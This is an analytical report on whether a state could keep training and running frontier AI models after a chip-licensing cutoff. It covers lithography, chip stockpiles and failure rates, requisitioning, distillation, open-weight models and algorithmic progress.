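Almost all of China's DUV machines came from ASML and, in smaller numbers, Nikon in Japan. The Dutch government began requiring export licences for ASML's best immersion machines in September 2023 and extended the requirement to two older models a year later. Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime. ASML's sales in China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, though many of the machines went to plants that make ordinary chips.

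China has bought an estimated 343 immersion lithography machines since 2012, far more than it needs to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. If each wafer needs 100 exposures and each machine completes 3,000 a day, about half its rated speed, one machine could handle 900 wafers a month, and six could handle the 5,000 needed for 1.5 million Ascends. Not every machine is accurate enough for this work, and their performance will decline if ASML stops servicing them. But a government that prioritised AI would have many to choose from, so a ban on new machines would do little for several years to reduce its AI chip production.

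Chinese-made lithography machines would matter once the imported ones wore out. SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, in September 2025, according to the Financial Times, and production of domestic immersion machines began in 2026. UBS estimates that they are two to five years from high-volume manufacturing, which would mean between 2028 and 2031.

An EUV machine would let SMIC make better chips in fewer steps, but it is further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had finished China's prototype early that year. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even 2030 would be fast compared with ASML, which built its first prototype in 2001 and took almost two decades to get from there to commercial chips.

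Huawei is also trying to get round the problem by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Stacking is harder with large chips, because each layer is more likely to contain a defect and both layers must work. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from phone-sized processors would work, but only 1 or 2 percent of those made from 800 mm² processors would, unless Huawei could test the pieces before stacking them and discard the bad ones.

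### What Chinese laboratories use

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*. That is about 81,000 H100 equivalents by Epoch AI's conversion. Shortages of memory and other parts limit Huawei to making a few hundred thousand of these chips in 2026, so it may need more than a year to fill the order.

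DeepSeek intends to run finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips. It still trains on Nvidia chips, as do most leading Chinese laboratories. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascends, but they could not complete a run. Much of the trouble is with the software. Developers have spent nearly two decades finding and fixing faults in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018.

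Other Chinese companies have also trained models on domestic chips. Huawei trained its own 718-billion-parameter model on them, and the delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. These are the companies' own claims, and Huawei had a product to advertise.

DeepSeek's choice of Nvidia shows that Ascends are worse for training, but not that training on them is impossible, because DeepSeek could still get Nvidia chips and had no need to persist. A developer under a cutoff would have no alternative, and its government could send it Huawei's best engineers for as long as the work took. Epoch AI expects CANN to improve as more laboratories use it and report its faults, so a cutoff might help Huawei fix its main weakness sooner.

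Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack, and uses nearly four times as much electricity. China generates far more electricity than the United States, so its government may find this extra use easier to tolerate than a shortage of chips.

### Huawei after TSMC

Huawei once relied on TSMC as completely as Nvidia does. TSMC made its phone processors and its first Ascend 910, launched in 2019. When American rules ended that supply in September 2020, Huawei had a stockpile of finished chips but no factory that could make more of the same quality. Its phone business collapsed. But it kept its engineers, and in 2021 it spent 142.7 billion yuan, 22 percent of its revenue, on research and development.

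SMIC was meanwhile learning to make 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines. It started with a small, simple chip for mining bitcoin, which TechInsights took apart and identified in 2022. On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor TechInsights found was made by SMIC. Huawei had taken almost three years to replace TSMC as its supplier of phone processors, and the new chip was roughly comparable to those TSMC had started mass-producing in 2018.

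The recovery in AI chips was less complete than it looked. By McGuire's count, Huawei got nearly three million Ascend processors through the deception of TSMC, and he suspects that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C chips. A teardown of the 910C found a TSMC processor and Korean memory. The 950 is the first Ascend in years to rely mainly on SMIC, so 2026 is the first real test of how many AI chips China can make without tricking foreign factories into producing them.

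### Did the controls speed China up?

The state newspaper Global Times argues in an editorial, *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, that American controls accelerated China's efforts to build an AI industry that doesn't need American chips. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes industry observers who call the trend irreversible, whatever Washington does next. Jensen Huang similarly argued, while he ran Nvidia, that the policy had largely backfired. Nvidia had an interest in selling more chips, and Global Times in playing down the controls, but sales figures give their argument some support, since Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year when Chinese customers struggled to buy from Nvidia.

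McGuire draws the opposite conclusion. He expects the gap between the companies to widen and sees Huawei's slow progress as evidence that the controls work. China had also begun its effort long before the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and in 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for the country to supply most of its own chips within a decade.

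The two sides are partly describing different controls. A ban on selling finished chips sends customers to Huawei, which gains their money and their reports of faults. Bans on selling lithography machines and HBM limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. The ban on finished chips probably strengthened China's chip industry, but the bans on machines and memory probably held it back by more. Without them, SMIC could have bought EUV machines, and Huawei could have bought HBM from South Korea.

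McGuire forecast that Huawei would have no chip better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in the last quarter of 2027, but in September 2026 Huawei moved the main version forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times. Huawei has not explained where it will get the memory, so the new date is weak evidence of how many chips it can make.

For a licensing regime, the order of events matters more than the debate about the past. Denying a state memory and chipmaking machines for years before a dispute would leave it with less computing power to give a developer once the dispute began. Stopping only chip sales would give the state a reason to build its own plants and leave it the means to do so.

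### States that import their chips

A Gulf state could make almost no computing power for itself. Abu Dhabi's sovereign investment company, Mubadala, owns most of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, but the factories are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up trying to make 7-nanometre chips.

Even a rich state could not build its own chip plant quickly. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, even though it already had the process and the experts, and every supplier was willing to help. A Gulf state under a cutoff would have none of these advantages and could not buy the machines it needed.

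The state could ask China for chips instead. Huawei is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and Beijing supports the export of Chinese AI technology, but Huawei has few chips to spare. McGuire mentions American plans to sell 35,000 GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates. Each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so matching that shipment would take about 175,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, more than DeepSeek has ordered. Beijing might supply some of them for political reasons, and fewer would be enough to keep one developer training.

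### If the United States shielded the developer

American companies design most of the world's AI chips but depend on four other governments to get them made. To stop the supply, Taiwan would have to forbid TSMC to make and package processors for American customers, and South Korea would have to stop SK hynix and Samsung from selling them high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Netherlands could refuse new EUV machines and servicing to plants in the United States. Japan could withhold photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. Japanese companies make around 90 percent of it, and it lasts only months in storage.

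The United States could replace the processors most easily. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona plant for 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer yielded enough processors for 22 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, assuming 70 percent of the pieces work, the plant could make processors for about 5.3 million chips a year, close to Nvidia's entire output in 2026. The plant would have to drop its other customers, and Washington might have to take control of it from TSMC. Intel and Samsung also have advanced plants in the United States.

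Packaging and memory would be harder to produce domestically. The first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, which Nvidia celebrated in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production at a large Arizona plant in early 2028, and Intel can package some chips in New Mexico. Micron makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan, whose governments could stop production there, and expects the first wafers from a new Idaho plant in mid-2027. If Taiwan, South Korea and Japan acted together in early 2027, the United States could probably make few complete AI chips for a year or more.

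Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that no single Western market is large enough to sustain the investment the chip industry needs, and that the West can keep its lead over China only by pooling allied demand and production. By that reasoning, an American chip industry cut off from its allies would lose ground even after it built the plants it now lacks.

The allies would suffer sooner, because Washington could stop Cymer from supplying the light sources for ASML's EUV machines and withhold the American machines and design software that TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix use. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are also American treaty allies, and Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States. They would be risking their chip industries and their defence to keep new chips from a developer in the country that already has the most chips.

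## How long would the chips already in hand last?

A state that can't obtain more AI chips can still use the ones in its data centres. These fail slowly enough that a developer could keep training large models on them for years, but their share of the world's computing power would shrink every year.

### China's stock of chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the computing power that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or gained access to abroad by the end of 2025. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents:

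| Source | Median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Beijing could seize only the chips in China, about 1.8 million H100 equivalents. The rest are abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia, where local governments could block the developer's access to them.

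Epoch AI's figures for the same date give nearly the same total for chips inside China. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, or a little over a million H100 equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds 660,000 for smuggling (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which it puts at roughly a third of China's total.

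The two estimates agree partly because they share data. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and both build on the earlier CNAS estimate of smuggling. The smuggling figure is also the weakest part of each estimate. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of the smuggling, a rate it based partly on how often the authorities detect tax evasion.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the figure is for 16-bit operations, that would equal about 1.6 million H100s.

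Many of the chips are poorly suited to training. About half of the computing power China bought legally is in 1.5 million H20s, and a developer would need almost 670,000 H20s to match the speed of 100,000 H100s. But the stock has grown since 2025, and Huawei's 2026 output could add as much as 880,000 H100 equivalents, which would bring the total inside China to more than 2.5 million.

### Huawei's hoarded parts

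Huawei also stockpiled parts for chips it had not yet assembled. McGuire thinks it got nearly three million processors from TSMC by deception, enough for almost 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs, which use two each. The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that China also stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, and that 11.4 million of those stacks came from Samsung.

Most of the processors are probably now in finished chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the single-processor 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two processors each. Those shipments used about two million processors. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would use another 860,000. Unless SMIC made many of these processors, little of the TSMC hoard will remain at the end of 2026. Estimates of China's stock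 already include the finished chips, so adding the whole hoard to those estimates would count them twice.

### The Gulf states and the United States

A Gulf state's stock of chips could depend almost entirely on one data centre that is still being built. Epoch AI projected that Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, would reach 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and two million at the start of 2028. It is the only Gulf site in Epoch AI's comparison of the largest data centres. On that projection, if a cutoff began in December 2026, the Emirati government could seize an eighth as much computing power at the site as it could at the start of 2028.

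The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that it hosted about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, compared with 15 percent for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 percent was in China.

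American companies also run data centres abroad, so not all the chips they own are in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100 equivalents. An American developer could train a very large model on less than 1 percent of that.

### How fast the stock would shrink

A simple model shows how the stock changes from year to year:

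next year's stock = this year's stock × survival rate + new chips

The new chips are those that the state makes at home or smuggles in. If it starts with 500,000 H100s, loses 9 percent a year and gets no more, then after three years it has:

500,000 × 0.91³ ≈ 377,000

The 9 percent rate is probably too high, because it counts every chip fault in Meta's Llama 3 training run as a dead chip.

Records from the University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer come closer to measuring permanent failures. Its 608 H100s had eight memory faults that the chips could not repair by switching to spare memory. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned working paper, calculates a yearly rate from them:

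8 ÷ 608 × (365 ÷ 146 days) ≈ 3.3 percent

It puts permanent failures of all kinds at 4 percent. Eight faults are too few for a precise figure, and the true rate for memory alone could plausibly be between 1.4 and 6.5 percent. But 4 percent is a better estimate than 9, and at that rate the state would have about 442,000 chips left after three years.

Older machines also suggest that a developer would lose chips slowly. The software engineer Sean Goedecke lists several examples on his blog. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s in its Summit supercomputer from 2018 to 2024, and Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s. These examples are weaker evidence for a developer that has been cut off, because their owners could replace individual chips as they failed.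 Newer chips also run hotter. An unnamed Google chip architect quoted by Tom's Hardware expected data centre chips to last only one to three years under heavy use.

Failures may become more common as chips age. If the state lost 4 percent of its chips in the first year, 8 percent in the second and 16 percent in the third, it would have about 371,000 left, slightly fewer than if it lost 9 percent every year.

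A small supply of new chips would make up for these losses. If 4 percent of a stock of 500,000 H100 equivalents failed each year, replacing them would take 20,000, and at 9 percent it would take 45,000. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 480,000 into China in 2025. Even if enforcement stopped nine-tenths of that, the remaining 48,000 would replace the failed chips at either rate.

### Falling behind with the same chips

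The state's position relative to its rivals would worsen much faster. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Growth has since sped up. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year.

To find the stock's relative size after three years, divide the share of chips that survive by the growth of the rivals' clusters. With 9 percent losses and 2.5-fold growth, the result is:

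0.91³ ÷ 2.5³ ≈ 0.048

The stock would have about 5 percent of its starting relative size. Other assumptions give these results for a state that begins with 500,000 chips:

| Assumption | Chips after three years | Relative size if rivals grow 2.5-fold a year | Relative size if rivals grow 3.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 percent lost each year, none added | 377,000 | 4.8 percent | 2.1 percent |
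| 4 percent lost each year, none added | 442,000 | 5.7 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 4 percent lost each year, 100,000 added | 731,000 | 9.4 percent | 4.1 percent |

The chip failure rate makes little difference to the state's relative position, because rivals' growth has a much larger effect. In the last row, the state's stock grows by almost half, but its size relative to rivals' stocks still falls by more than 90 percent.

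A stock of 500,000 H100s would have matched Meta's Prometheus, the largest single data centre in the world in February 2026. At the start of 2028, about 460,000 of the state's chips would still work. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion alone will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by then, about eight times as many.

Rivals may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year and that the leading developers have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's computing power, which they can't do forever. If the largest clusters only doubled each year and a state lost 4 percent of its chips a year, its computing power relative to those clusters would fall to about 11 percent of the starting level after three years.

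### What a surviving cluster could train

For a regime that wants to prevent a dangerous model, the absolute number of chips matters more than the relative one. If 100,000 H100s in one place ran at 40 percent of their peak speed for 90 days, they would perform:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 60 percent of the computation used to train Grok 4, which Epoch AI describes as the largest known training run. The cluster could match that run in 146 days and would pass the 10²⁵ limit in three. It would take 11 days to match the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which Meta put at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

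Three years of chip failures would not slow the developer much. If 4 percent of the chips failed each year, 88,500 would still work after three years, and the 90-day run would take 102 days. If 9 percent failed each year, it would take 119 days. At the lower failure rate, the developer could complete about 11 runs of this size in those three years, and better algorithms would probably let it get more from each one.

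Some newer models probably took more computing power to train than Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a frontier run in three years would need 125 times as much computing power as one today. The developer could then still train models like those its rivals had built years before, but could not match their new models by scale alone.

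China already has sites of about the necessary size. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei had 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 and projects that it will reach 141,000 in early 2028. The Horinger site has only about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest data centre, but that is enough for a large training run. If all its chips could work together at the 30 percent of peak speed that Huawei has reported, the site could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 19 times the 10²⁵ limit.

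### What a state can do that a company can't

A company under a cutoff has only its own chips, but a government can also take chips that belong to others. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law lets the authorities requisition civilian property once they declare a mobilisation. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other orders. A Gulf ruler who owns much of the local technology industry may only need to tell its companies to hand over their chips.

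The 100,000 H100 equivalents in the example are about 5.5 percent of the total in China at the end of 2025. Taking over one large site would be the quickest way to get them. Gathering the chips from smaller data centres would mean moving 12,500 eight-chip servers and finding the power, cooling and network equipment to run them together, which could take months. A mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips would also be hard to use in a single run, because the two need different software.

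Requisitioning chips from other companies would harm the country, because the chips would stop serving those companies' customers, including banks, manufacturers and rival AI developers. The companies might also hide chips or place their next ones abroad. A government could avoid some of this harm by compensating the companies, or by taking the chips only for the few months that a run lasts.

A government can also run chips for longer than a company would find profitable. Large cloud companies write off the cost of their chips over five or six years, but they may replace working ones sooner if a newer model does more with the same electricity. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its share of the server need about 1.5 kilowatts and a B200 about 2.1. Since the B200 computes 2.5 times as fast, a company could get 77 percent more computing power from the same electricity by replacing its H100s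 with B200s, but a state that can't buy B200s has no reason to unplug its H100s.

The cost of electricity would not force a government that had already decided to defy the licensing regime to stop running its chips. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, 100,000 H100s would use about $100 million worth of electricity a year before cooling, compared with a purchase price of about $3 billion. The government could easily pay that, though it would have to find about 150 megawatts of supply.

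### Buying before the ban

All these estimates start from the chips a state owns today, but a state that expected a revocation would buy more first. The clearest measured example is the rush for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024. According to The Decoder, Samsung alone shipped seven million stacks of HBM to China in the month between US controls being announced and taking effect. That was more than half of China's stockpile, and enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs.

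Chinese buyers had expected the controls for months. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes CSIS as saying the American plan had leaked to Bloomberg in August. Chinese chipmakers had also bought many lithography machines before Dutch controls took full effect.

A developer that orders chips ahead of a cutoff may not receive them all in time. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four large Chinese internet companies, worried about new controls, had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, most of them for delivery in 2024. The United States restricted those chips in October, before Nvidia could deliver the later orders. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chip with no grace period, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders it could no longer use.

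A licensing regime would probably have to give a developer notice, hear its defence and allow an appeal before revoking its licence. The longer this took, the more chips the backing state could buy. To prevent this, the regime would have to freeze chip deliveries when it opened an investigation, although that would punish a developer that might have done nothing wrong.

A state could cheaply stockpile enough chips to make up for those that fail. To have 500,000 working chips after three years with 4 percent annual losses, it would need to start with 565,000. But if rivals' clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, the state would need to start with about 8.8 million chips to have the same size relative to them three years later. That equals 44 percent of all the AI computing power that the main chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, and would cost more than $260 billion at $30,000 a chip.

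A state does not always stockpile chips when it can. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. But Beijing restricted imports, and Chinese companies took only a small share of the chips that Washington approved. A Chinese government that expected to lose access within a year would have had good reason to take them all.

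## What could the developer still do with models it has already trained?

Cutting off a developer's computing power doesn't take away the models it has already trained. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Running a model takes so few chips that a developer could lose 99 percent of a large cluster and still use every model it had trained.

### One copy on one server

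Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral published in autumn 2026, makes a convenient example because its size is public. Mistral (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 52 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). Each of those parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs:

2 × 52 billion ≈ 10¹¹ operations

At 4 bits per parameter, the weights should take up 525 gigabytes. The published file is about 610 gigabytes, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, probably because Mistral kept some parameters at higher precision. It would still fit in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s, or on a portable drive.

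Mistral recommends running the model on four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips. It trained the model on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, so running one copy takes about a thousandth as many chips as training did.

If the regime ordered the developer to delete its weights, the developer could erase them in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. No test can prove that every copy is gone. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, says in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that it is much harder to cut off access to weights that people have copied all over the internet. He was arguing for publishing models, but the same difficulty would hamper a regime trying to enforce a revocation.

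### How many people and agents it could serve

Although one server can run the model, it can't serve a whole country. Suppose that eight H100s achieve 10 percent of their peak speed while generating text (a lower share than in training, because the chips wait longer for data from memory). They would produce:

8 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.1 ÷ (1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7,600 tokens per second

That is enough for about 150 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) writing 50 tokens a second each. But the server must also hold each agent's recent work in memory, and the weights leave only about 30 gigabytes free. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its V3 model needed about 70 kilobytes for each token it kept in memory. At that rate, 30 gigabytes would be enough for four agents with 100,000 tokens each. Adding a second server would raise the number to about 95, because the two could share one copy of the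 weights, though the connection between them would slow the agents somewhat.

For a public service, the number of chips depends mainly on how much each person uses the model. If demand were spread evenly over the day and the servers had enough memory, ten million people would need roughly these numbers of H100s:

| Daily use per person | Tokens | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| A few short answers | 5,000 | 600 |
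| The same questions with long reasoning | 50,000 | 6,000 |
| An agent working for five and a half hours | 1,000,000 | 120,000 |

Long reasoning makes answers to hard questions more accurate, but it takes more computing power because the model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. A developer short of chips would have to choose between serving more people and using longer reasoning. With the 100,000 H100s of the earlier example, it could easily provide a chatbot for ten million people, but not an agent for each of them.

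Better software would let the developer do more with the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the rated computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Some of the difference comes from newer hardware, which a developer under a cutoff could not buy.

A developer that had run out of chips for a large model could also switch to a smaller one with published weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Mistral Large 4 both have published weights. GLM-5.3-Flash has less than a third as many parameters, but it scored 42 on a general intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 38 for the preview version of Mistral's model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses about a third as many operations per token.

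### Further training by reinforcement learning

A developer can also improve a model it already has through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as programming jobs, software scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful methods more likely. Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and then spent three more weeks on this kind of training. Lautier reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of using a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent. If Mistral used all 3,800 chips throughout, a developer with 20,000 H100s could do as much training in about ten days.

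Reinforcement learning used to take a small part of the compute needed to train a model. DeepSeek reported using about 147,000 chip-hours to turn its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, about 5 percent of what V3 itself had taken. That would take three days on 2,000 H100s. The share has risen since. DeepSeek said that later training for V3.2, from December 2025, took more than 10 percent as much compute as the initial training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed the two stages using roughly equal compute.

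Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. This makes China's large stock of H20s more useful for reinforcement learning than their training speed suggests. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, so a developer could use H20s to generate the attempts and save its better chips for updating the weights.

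### How laboratories divide their compute

The leading laboratories use roughly half their compute to serve customers. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, and infers from the company's profit margin that it spent another $2.7 billion on inference, or about 40 percent of the total.

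Only a small part of the research budget goes to training the models that customers eventually use. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research.

The laboratories don't publish a separate figure for the compute they use for reinforcement learning. But these budgets suggest that a developer under a cutoff could free many chips for training by cancelling most of its experiments, as well as by closing its public service. It might fall behind without those experiments, depending on where better algorithms come from.

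### How fast algorithms improve

Published estimates of how much training compute better algorithms save range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

The figure of about 3-fold a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues of more than 200 language models built between 2012 and 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard texts, and found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about 4-fold a year.

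The 60-fold estimate is from a quick analysis that Aaron Scher, one of the researchers who reviewed plans for halting dangerous AI, posted on LessWrong in December 2025. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a benchmark score falls after some model has reached it. Catching up is easier than leading, because later developers know the goal is possible, can read about the methods and can train on the leaders' outputs. Training aimed at the skills a benchmark tests also raises scores on it, but has little effect on the older measure, word prediction.

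If a cutoff left a developer with 2,000 H100s, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, about an eightieth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The developer would have to wait four years before it could train a model equal to Grok 4 in 90 days if the computation required fell 3-fold each year, or 13 months if it fell 60-fold each year.

It might not have to wait at all. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, along with estimates of the compute behind each model:

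| Model | Release | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 six months after Grok 4's release, with about an eighty-sixth of the compute. Alibaba's model had come almost as close within weeks of that release, with even less compute, so most of the reduction in compute came from differences between developers rather than from six months of new ideas. Epoch AI classes its compute figure for Grok 4 as speculative, and the margins of error on the scores are wider than the gaps between the three models.

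In about 85 days, 2,000 H100s could perform as many operations as were used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a total below the usual regulatory limit of 10²⁵. The developer would also need to know Moonshot's methods and have comparable data, and a model with the same benchmark score might be less useful in practice. Even so, any regime that sets its limits in operations would have to lower them repeatedly as methods improved.

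### Learning from another model's outputs

A developer can save much of the work by training its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. The weaker model learns from step-by-step solutions instead of having to find them by trial and error.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training on that much material takes little compute. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model, or six per active parameter, so a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would need:

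6 × (5.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 10²² operations

The developer's 2,000 H100s could do that in about three and a half hours. A smaller set of examples can work too. In 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 problems with worked solutions generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model outscored OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

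Distillation has limits. Alibaba's model had already learned most of the mathematics it needed in its original training, and the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge. A developer that relies on distillation also depends on someone else to build a better model to learn from. Mistral told Journal du Net that it had used distillation much less than its competitors and had gained most from reinforcement learning.

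The regime could ask the other laboratories to close the developer's accounts, but they, like cloud companies, would have trouble identifying which accounts are the developer's. Collecting outputs from their models is also easier to hide than renting thousands of chips, because each account needs to send only a few hundred questions.

### Downloading a better model

The developer could also download a newer model. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) described this gap as slightly wider than the one Epoch AI had measured in October 2025.

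Other measurements put the gap higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The LessWrong article *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's average would give a gap of nearly eight months. The article also warns that some companies hosting open models run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

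Suppose open models trail the best closed ones by eight months. If other companies kept publishing their models, the developer could expect to have the equal of today's best closed model within a year, even if it trained nothing after the cutoff. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* makes the same point about regulation in general, predicting that new capabilities will usually be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

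The gap might grow if China were the backing state. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, and a cutoff broad enough to hold back one Chinese developer would probably leave the others with fewer chips too. A Gulf state could keep downloading Chinese models however few chips it had. The regime could ban companies in member states from publishing the weights of their most capable models, but models already online would stay there, and China might not be a member.

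### Does a shortage of chips slow the research too?

The estimates of algorithmic progress come from a period when the industry's compute was growing quickly. If researchers find better algorithms by running large experiments, a developer whose compute is cut off will discover fewer such algorithms and fall behind in software as well as hardware.

OpenAI's budget supports this view, since the company spent most of its research compute on work other than final training runs. Mistral's experience supports it too. Guillaume Lample, one of Mistral's founders, told Journal du Net that a lack of compute had kept the company from releasing models more often. According to Lample, Mistral trained Large 4 with a third to half as many chips as most Chinese laboratories use. Lautier reports that even with its improvements, the published version ranks only fifth among open-weight models on Artificial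 Analysis's general index.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found a further reason to doubt that a small developer can rely on better algorithms to make up for limited computing power. Earlier work had estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach's team tested the main improvements on small models and added estimates for the rest, they could account for a reduction of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. A developer confined to small runs would gain less from such an improvement, even if the method were public.

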